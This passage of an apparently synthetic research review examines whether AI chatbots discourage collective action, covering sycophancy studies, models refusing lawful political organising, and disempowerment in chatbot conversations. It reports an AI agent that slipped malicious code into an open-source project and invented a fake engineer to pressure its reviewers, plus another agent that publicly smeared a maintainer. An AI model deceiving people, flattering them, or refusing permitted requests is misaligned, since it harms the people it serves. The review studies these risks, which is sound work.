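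People also seem to lose motivation when they go back to working without AI. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu and colleagues report four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did everyday tasks such as writing an email or thinking up ideas. Those who had AI help with one task but not the next found the second task less interesting and more boring, although they felt more in control. None of the tasks involved a cause that people cared about.

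These experiments tested people minutes after they stopped using the AI, so the results can't show whether the effect would disappear by the next morning or grow over a year of daily use.

### Being told that you are right

Some chatbots flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

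The researchers then ran two experiments on how such flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. After talking to the flattering chatbot, people felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. People rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use that AI again.

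The experiments show that sycophancy makes people less ready to make up after a personal quarrel. They didn't measure whether people seek common ground in politics. They also had no control group without a chatbot conversation, so some of the difference between the sycophantic and critical chatbots could come from the critical one making people more apologetic.

A flattering chatbot could make the members of a movement more determined while making it harder for them to act together. An analyst who feels surer that she is right about the licence may be angrier and more likely to object. But collective action also requires people to get along. If two analysts quarrel over the wording of a joint objection, and each asks an assistant who is right and hears that she is, they may never finish it.

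### Feeling more capable

Many people who use AI every day say that it makes them more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. The participants recorded examples of how they used chatbots, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

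Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. Some described standing up to people with power over them. One woman said AI had helped her get an abusive manager fired, and another said it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A father in Singapore had learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good. Stories like these would be surprising if AI generally made people passive.

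But the participants rarely felt that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or technology. Their sense that they could help bring about collective change stayed the same or fell. A German actor and writer spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. In van Zomeren's analysis, the belief that predicts collective action is largely about what the group can achieve rather than what one person can do, so someone can feel more capable at work and at home while expecting less from a protest.

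The study can't show that AI caused either feeling. It had no comparison group, and people who find a chatbot useless are unlikely to use it every day. People may also be wrong about what AI has done for them. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains could be illusory or could weaken skills people will need later.

Participants mostly kept using chatbots even after serious mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself but kept using AI. People might likewise keep using an AI office assistant that gave poor advice about objections if it was good at everything else.

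### From a puzzle to a cause

Skipping a fraction problem harms nobody, and the participants got the same pay whether they solved it or not. Someone who believes a licence is dangerous has a much stronger reason to persist. If she gives up, colleagues may notice, and she can change her mind the next day. But objecting to a licence takes far more work than solving a fraction problem, and the reward is distant and uncertain, so a small loss of patience might matter more.

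A rough calculation shows how an emotional effect could shrink on its way to political action. Suppose that a soothing assistant lowers people's sense of injustice by half a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ from one another. Suppose also that van Zomeren's correlation of 0.35 is entirely causal. Willingness to act would then fall by 0.175 standard deviations. Behaviour usually changes less than intentions do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments and found that changing people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by 0.36. The fall in action would therefore be

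$$0.5 \times 0.35 \times \frac{0.36}{0.66} \approx 0.095$$

standard deviations. If 40% of people would otherwise have objected, about 36% still would.

If each of the regulator's six willing analysts had the same chance of dropping out, roughly one in ten, the average number of objections would fall from six to about 4.2. The calculation covers only one motive, and an assistant that also made objecting look futile could reduce objections further. But the calculation assumes a fairly strong effect on people's sense of injustice, and nobody has shown that an ordinary chatbot has one.

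Detecting a fall from 40% to 36% would take about 2,300 people in each group, far more than most of these experiments had. It would also require measuring a different outcome. Researchers could work with a union or a professional association whose members face a real decision with a deadline. They could randomly assign each member an assistant that comforts them, one that helps them plan, or one that does neither. They could then check the organisation's records to see who filed an objection or came to the meeting. To find out why people acted or didn't, researchers would also need to measure members' anger, belief in the group and identification with it before the decision.

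Such a trial should last several weeks, because people use an assistant repeatedly and may recover from one discouraging session. It should also assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to each version of the assistant. If teammates had different versions, they would influence one another, and the researchers could not tell whether one person's silence had kept her colleagues quiet.

Employers could provide similar evidence without experimenting on anyone's emotions. A large agency that introduces an AI assistant office by office could compare how many objections, grievances and requests for review staff file before and after their office gets it. If the agency chose the order of offices at random, a consistent fall would be strong evidence that the assistant reduced objections. The agency would still need to check whether staff had less to complain about, for instance by asking them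 anonymously which decisions they had opposed but not challenged.

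## What deployed chatbots do when people want to act

In the experiments on persuasion, emotion and reliance, researchers usually decided how the chatbot would behave, so the results can't show what happens when someone asks a deployed chatbot for help with a strike or a complaint. To find that out, researchers have sent political requests to popular models, compared AI advice with human advice, and studied what real users wrote to and about chatbots.

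### The same strike in three places

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. (This is not the Liu team that studied persistence.) Four models came from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small models that anyone can download and run.

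In one request, a citizen wants to organise a peaceful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. The researchers wrote variants of this request that differed in three ways.

- **Country.** The strike takes place in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Only the names of the cities and the government change.
- **Collective-action potential.** The citizen no longer wants to organise anyone, and asks for help researching and publishing her own opinion of the policy.
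- **Political direction.** The citizen supports the policy instead of opposing it.

The researchers did this for 18 policies and six kinds of action, including petitions, boycotts and sit-ins, so each model received 216 political requests. If a model helps with a strike in Lyon but not with an identical one in Wuhan, a general reluctance to discuss strikes can't explain the difference.

The table shows how often each group of models refused requests written in English. The first three columns of figures compare countries, and the last two compare organising with expressing an opinion.

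| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place | Organising | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more than three times as often as the same requests about another country. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. The models treated invented towns much like foreign ones, so they weren't simply reacting to place names.

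Two AI systems classified each response as a refusal or not, which could have introduced errors. But when people checked a sample of 480 responses without seeing the AI labels, they found a similar gap between requests about China (77% refused) and those about foreign countries (22%).

### Opinion and organising

The Chinese-developed models also refused to help with organising more often than with expressing an opinion, whichever side the user was on. The refusal rate rose from 24% for opinions to 54% for organising when requests supported the government, and from 42% to 66% when they opposed it. The models therefore refused to help people rally peacefully behind the government more often than they refused to help people criticise it. Censors of Chinese social media make a similar distinction between organising and expressing an opinion.

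The models behind this average differed widely. Doubao refused organising requests 49 percentage points more often than opinion requests, Qwen 42 points and Kimi 19 points, but DeepSeek refused them 2 points less often. DeepSeek turned down 90% of all requests about China, so it had little room to refuse organising more often there. With only four models, choosing different products could have changed the result considerably.

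The researchers also asked for help with apolitical events, such as a book drive for a library, to check whether the models tended to refuse organising requests of any kind. The Chinese-developed models refused to organise these events only 8 percentage points more often than they refused to write about them. But this comparison is based on 48 responses, and once the analysis accounts for there being only four models, it can't firmly establish that asking for organising help raises refusals more when the event is political.

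These models also refused 42% of the requests to criticise a government without involving anyone else. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of these solo requests as not mobilising anyone. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

One possible explanation is that a company could get into serious trouble for allowing too much but risks little by refusing too much. A government that tolerates some criticism to learn about problems would lose that information. An analyst using such a model would lose help finding colleagues who object, and often help writing her own objection.

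### Half-answers in Chinese

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. The gap between organising and opinion was nearly 30 points, about the same as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries was only 18 points, compared with 62 in English.

This is partly because the models refused less openly in Chinese. In 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, they gave heavily qualified help, steered the user towards official channels or otherwise avoided the task without saying no. They did this in only 2% of English answers. If these responses count as unhelpful, the Chinese-language gap between China and foreign countries widens to 32 percentage points.

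A half-answer is a form of what Margaret Roberts calls friction. Someone who gets three vague paragraphs about following the proper procedures may conclude that organising a petition is complicated and probably not worth it. That would reduce their motivation as well as their ability to act, but the researchers tested only models, so they couldn't observe this effect on people.

### Where the refusals come from

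Chinese law restricts what AI services may say about politics, which may explain these refusals, but comparing countries can't prove that the law caused them. Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, design and developers' commercial choices, and the legal rules were not assigned at random.

Comparisons between the groups also depend heavily on which models are in them. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, than for equally harmful requests unrelated to politics. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded.

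The strike requests are better evidence, because they compare each model with itself. They show that mentioning China changes what a model will do, but not why. The developer might have written an explicit rule, training against other harms might have affected how the model handles political requests, or the model might have learned the pattern from its training data.

The American models are a further reason for caution. Nearly all of their refusals concerned organising in China. The published figures imply that they refused about 45% of such requests, and about two-thirds of those that opposed the government. American companies don't need a Chinese regulator's approval to release a model, but they may have wanted to avoid helping users do something that could get them arrested. Their models may also have picked up some of the sensitivity from text written under censorship. In a related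 finding, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

How a restriction is added matters for people outside China. A filter on a company's own website affects only people who use that website, but a restriction in the model itself affects everyone who downloads a copy, including a foreign firm that builds an office assistant on it. The small downloadable models also refused more often when a request concerned China, but the study can't separate the two kinds of restriction.

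### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) makes a somewhat stronger case that regulation is a cause. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They ban content that endangers "social stability", among other things, and require any service with "the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

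Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor, and 30 less sensitive topics. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

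The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics. If Chinese models were simply less capable, or if their customers wanted shorter answers, they should have refused harmless questions as often as sensitive ones. Models refused more in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored training data played a part, but this difference was small compared with the gap between the two countries' models.

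ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. This fits the theory that regulation changed later models, but ChatGLM is a single example, and because it came from a university, its developers may have had other reasons to restrict it less. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish causation.

Some answers were false instead of missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Someone hearing of Liu for the first time might not notice the mistake, so this kind of censorship does most harm to people who aren't yet politically informed. It might also keep a would-be organiser from learning about earlier protests, though the researchers asked factual questions and didn't ask for help taking political action.

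### What a refusal takes away

A chatbot that refuses to help plan a strike reduces the user's ability to act but may not affect her motivation. She can still phone her colleagues, and she may even become more determined, as some Chinese internet users did when they noticed new censorship.

When a chatbot refuses to help an organiser, how much ability she loses depends on what she would have done without AI. Suppose writing leaflets, a timetable and messages to volunteers takes ten hours alone and one hour with a chatbot's help. A refusal puts her back to ten hours, the time every organiser needed a few years ago. She is worse off than she was before chatbots only if she has forgotten how to do the work herself, or if her opponents still have a chatbot that helps them. For example, an employer who can draft a reply to every leaflet in minutes would have an advantage over strikers whose chatbot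 refuses to help.

China's special requirement for services that could mobilise people is fairly good evidence that the government wants to control this ability, so some of the refusals may be deliberate pacification. But neither study measured how many people ask chatbots for help with organising, or whether anyone gave up after being refused.

### Private answers to shared problems

A chatbot could also discourage collective action without refusing anything, by treating a political grievance as a private one. It might tell an analyst who complains about the licence to speak to her manager and take care of herself. The closest research is about personal troubles, and its results are mixed.

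*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts in an online advice community. The models' replies included words for warning signs about as often as the human replies did, but advised leaving less often. In one post, a woman's partner was tracking her location and restricting her friendships. The person who wrote the top reply called this abuse and told her to leave. One model's reply included the question, "Have you tried having an open conversation about how his behavior makes you feel?"

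In politics, the equivalent would be a chatbot that agrees a decision is unjust and then recommends talking to the person who made it. But the most popular reply in an online community isn't always the wisest, since strangers can tell someone to leave without living with the consequences. The models also had only one side's account.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) likewise found that AI advice was closer than human advice to four themes: self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing. The professional help theme was partly outward-looking, since its defining phrases included getting legal advice and joining a support group. Participants in an earlier study, *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024), found chatbots sympathetic about prejudice but poor at suggesting what to do about it, though those chatbots are now several generations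 old.

The pattern reverses for verbal harassment. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) divides advice to victims into "approach" strategies, such as confronting the harasser, reporting him or seeking support, and "avoidance" strategies, such as ignoring him or keeping away. About 65% of the strategies AI models suggested were approach strategies, compared with 44% for human experts and 26% for other people.

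People also seem to be using AI to complain at work. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a survey of 200 human resources professionals in the UK, 60% of whom suspected that AI had played a part in at least one employee grievance. Their suspicions are weak evidence, and Irwin Mitchell, a law firm, may gain clients by warning employers about such complaints. Still, if AI generally talked people out of complaining, employers should be noticing fewer grievances rather than complaining about more.

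A grievance usually concerns one employee, though, and people who each get help with their own complaint may never learn about one another. To test whether chatbots treat shared problems as individual ones, researchers could describe the same unfair decision as affecting either one worker or a whole office, then count how often the reply mentions colleagues or a union. The strike requests don't test this, because the user has already decided to organise.

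### One and a half million conversations

Tests with invented requests don't show how often real users meet a problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

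To protect users' privacy, the team used Clio, a tool that has an AI model read the conversations, rate them and summarise groups of similar ones. They could study the ratings and summaries without reading people's messages.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't match her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she values nature more. Or she might send the planners a comment it wrote for her that misstates her position.

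Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, the team mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, and for ones in which users handed the chatbot moral judgements, or decisions or actions that depended on their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, which the researchers treat as a risk factor rather than as disempowerment itself. Disempowerment potential was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even at a rate well below one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases each day.

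The summaries describe some users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send each one, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. A few users later regretted sending a message Claude had written, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

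When users rated conversations, they gave positive ratings more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, much as people preferred flattering replies in the sycophancy experiments. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. The researchers also tested an AI model of the kind used to score replies in Anthropic-style training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

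Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to the models. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

We can conclude little from this about political passivity. The regulator's assistant would probably have passed the test, because it described the procedure accurately and the analyst made her own choice. Only the sudden absence of objections from all twelve analysts would have looked suspicious, and rating conversations one at a time can't detect that. A single transcript also can't show whether the user later voted, joined a strike or changed her mind.

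Some of the harm also involved the opposite of passivity, as a few users took real-world action on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. The low rate of severe cases is therefore no reason to think pacification is rare. AI companies could study pacification more directly with the same privacy-preserving tools, by finding conversations where users mention a protest, a strike or a formal complaint and checking whether the replies made the next step easier or harder.

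### Users who fought for a chatbot

Attachment to a chatbot can also lead people to protest. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X during those nine days. Two researchers read every post and sorted the reasons people gave. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27% expressed an emotional bond with it, and 6% did both. One user wrote that the companion they called Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

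Many people grieve over a discontinued product without demanding anything. Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private grief into a shared demand, and tested this by searching the posts for words from three lists. The first list measured how strongly a post complained about lost choice. The second identified claims about users' rights, consent or say in decisions, and the third identified language about friendship, grief or betrayal.

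Of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any way, 28% contained claims about rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. They were not significantly more likely to contain the language of grief. The next table separates the posts by how strong the complaint was.

| Complaint about lost choice | Posts | Also claimed rights | Also expressed attachment or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
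| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the 16 posts in the last row that also claimed rights. That row has so few posts that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The average account posted about four times, so a few determined users might have written many of the 16. Saying that a company forced a change on you is also close to saying "we had a right to choose", so some overlap between the two claims is unsurprising. The result fits the idea that people push back when someone openly takes away a freedom, but it can't show that lost choice caused the protest.

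Greater dependence may also have given users more reason to protest, because it made leaving harder. People who dislike a product can usually leave or complain, and they have more reason to complain if leaving is difficult. Many #Keep4o users believed that their companion existed only inside GPT-4o, so switching to a competitor would not have brought it back. Lai found few posts about moving elsewhere.

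The campaign counts against the simple view that people who rely on AI become too passive to resist a powerful company. But posting on X takes little effort, and the study included only people who spoke up, so it can't show what share of attached users stayed silent. The company's chief executive acknowledged the feedback when he restored the model, though the study can't separate the hashtag's effect from that of complaints made elsewhere.

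The users were also fighting to keep an AI system, which is different from resisting one. Their loyalty could make it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, because its users as well as its owner would oppose switching it off. The twelve analysts who had let the licence pass might well file objections if the regulator took away their office assistant.

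## Case reports and surveys of the people best placed to resist AI

The maintainer of an open-source program, whose code anyone can read and use, can single-handedly block changes to it, whereas it took thousands of #Keep4o users to change one company's mind. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get past one such maintainer by inventing people who agreed with it.

### A student, a maintainer and two fake accounts

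The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven AI models could hack simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 (*Incident Report*, 2026).

In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into myNetwork, a program that scans networks. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas whom Reuters (2026) later identified, noticed the code while looking for projects that would improve his CV, and posted a warning. The agent replied from the account that had proposed the change and claimed that the code was harmless. It also posed as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the change.

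Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He turned to Claude to confirm his suspicions, and then held firm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made the AI that had helped the attack. The maintainer eventually rejected the code.

The agent pressured the maintainer to approve the code, which is different from trying to make the maintainer passive. If the maintainer had lost heart and stopped answering messages, the attack would have failed. Demir's case is closer to pacification, because the agent needed him to be quiet. But it tried to change his belief that the code was malicious, not his willingness to warn people about malicious code, so withdrawing the warning would have been a result of persuasion. Nobody measured his motivation or the maintainer's.

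Fake colleagues might succeed more often when the facts are harder to check. Demir could settle the argument by examining the code, but an analyst who thinks a licence is dangerous has no equivalent test. Two confident strangers who disagree with her might be enough to make her drop her objection.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says in its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. AISI found no resulting harm, but thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

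The attempt also gave critics of AI developers a new argument. Demir now thinks developers should understand AI better before they improve it further. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI cited systems that try to trick people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

### Other attempts on named people

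A human attacker had already used fake accounts this way. In 2022, Lasse Collin was maintaining the compression tool XZ Utils largely alone when several accounts, probably fake, complained that he was working too slowly. Collin had told the project's mailing list about his mental health problems. He gradually gave more control to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who in early 2024 added a hidden way into computers that used the tool. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

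This case is much closer to pacification than the myNetwork one, because the complaints exploited a tired person's doubts about whether he could carry on. Collin might have handed over some of the work anyway. Whoever ran the campaign had to be patient for years, but an AI agent could run many like it at once.

An AI agent also attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib. In February 2026, he rejected the agent's code because the project wanted a human contributor, and the agent published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice. The attack didn't silence Shambaugh, who responded with a public account of the incident, but he thought such an attack could work against the right person.

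The clearest attempt to silence critics came from a state. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the chatbot to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents. According to these reports, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate one dissident and spread a false story that another had died. The case is good evidence of intent, but the user mainly used ChatGPT to edit the reports, and the Stasi used similar tactics without computers.

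No comparable record has surfaced of clown attacks on AI safety researchers.

### A letter that the boss signed too

Employees of AI companies are a good group to check for pacification, since many of them use the systems every day and could refuse to build them. On 28 July 2026, the day AISI discovered its rogue agent, 1,134 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers by the next day.

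Signing the letter was less defiant than it sounds. It asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but not for a slowdown now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so many signers were agreeing with their employer. Signers also disagreed with one another about what the letter meant, as The Decoder found in comments some of them left.

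Even so, almost a quarter of the first signers withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The anonymous signers may have been worried about strangers online or future employers rather than their current managers. But some of them would probably not have signed if they had to give their names, so the size of a public protest depends partly on how much it exposes the people who join.

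Jacob Coxon, one of the named signers, soon went much further, announcing on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

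Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. In a threshold model, those colleagues could matter more than Coxon himself, because they can still refuse work and notice problems from the inside, and their example gives others a reason to think that they too can object and stay.

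### The people who didn't sign

None of this shows how many employees wanted to object but stayed silent. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign a letter, the number who wanted to sign but were too discouraged to do so could be 100 or 1,500. Others who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

A list experiment could help separate these possibilities, because it lets people admit something without being identified. Researchers show half the staff, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "In the past year, I decided not to raise a safety concern." If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.2, about 30% of the staff have held back a concern. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage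 points.

Finding out why staff kept quiet would be harder. People know if they kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, but they may not know that an assistant's gloomy answers discouraged them. To detect that influence, researchers would have to compare staff who used different assistants.

### Contracts, shares and subpoenas

Companies can also keep insiders quiet without AI, and the evidence for this is much stronger. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

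Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns.

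In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it had an anonymous hotline for staff.

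Contracts like these make a person less likely to speak out but don't change what she thinks, so she can speak as soon as the company releases her. Even without such a contract, owning shares has a milder influence, because anyone whose savings depend on a company's value has a reason to hope that its critics are wrong.

Critics outside the companies face legal pressure. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small non-profit Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Elon Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

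Encode and Achiam both kept speaking out. Encode helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", and Achiam signed it. But a subpoena could have discouraged other small organisations that nobody has heard from.

Political money can pressure legislators. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. The fund's leaders argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation, and said they wanted national rules. Spending against one candidate might deter others from sponsoring similar bills, but several states have passed such laws anyway. California's, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic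 risks.

Someone who already controls an insider's contract, pay and legal bills has less need for a chatbot that discourages resistance. These methods also target insiders directly, while a chatbot's influence on any one of them is uncertain. But these methods leave documents. OpenAI gave up its clause after journalists published it, and an employer who learned from that might prefer a method that leaves less written evidence. This is a guess about motive, and there is no known case of a company doing it.

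### Who asks a chatbot how to vote

Evidence about the general public comes mostly from surveys of voters. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) reports a survey of adults across the UK. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Election Analysis) reports a survey about the Scottish Parliament election by researchers at the University of Strathclyde. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a US poll by Change Research. The surveys asked about different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

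| Survey | People and date | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity; 2026 | Had used AI to help decide who to vote for in an upcoming election | 4.5% |
| The same | The same | Were open to using AI to help decide how to vote in future | 14.1% |
| Election Analysis | People in Scotland aged 16 and over; election of 7 May 2026 | Had used a chatbot to help decide who to vote for | 7% |
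| caucusai | 1,892 Americans, weighted to match registered voters; 5 to 10 May 2026 | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |

*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) uses the first two figures to claim that, before the UK's local elections in May, one in seven voters were open to chatbot voting advice and nearly 5% had used it. But the survey covered adults, some of whom don't vote, and 4.5% of the sample is only about 96 people. In Scotland, 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, although 13% of those aged 16 to 24 had used one to help choose a candidate or party.

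Use of chatbots for political information seems to be growing. Yousefi and colleagues found that about a fifth of the UK adults they surveyed get political information from chatbots, compared with 9% in a different survey from 2024. But Election Analysis cites a 2024 figure of 13% for eligible voters who asked AI for information relevant to their vote, so the size of the increase depends partly on which question was asked.

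Even frequent use doesn't show that chatbots discourage people from taking part in politics. Among those who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% said the answers had made them view the politician less favourably, and 9.6% said more favourably. These responses don show whether they became less likely to vote. In a separate study of chatbots during one election, AISI concluded that widespread fears about chatbots' political impact "may be somewhat exaggerated", though it tested only a few models in short sessions.

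Chatbots could still accidentally keep people from voting. Demos tested five AI products on a single day before the Scottish election, and Local Government Lawyer (2026) reports that the errors included the wrong election date and wrong information about whether voters needed identification. Someone determined to vote might miss the election because they believed the wrong date.

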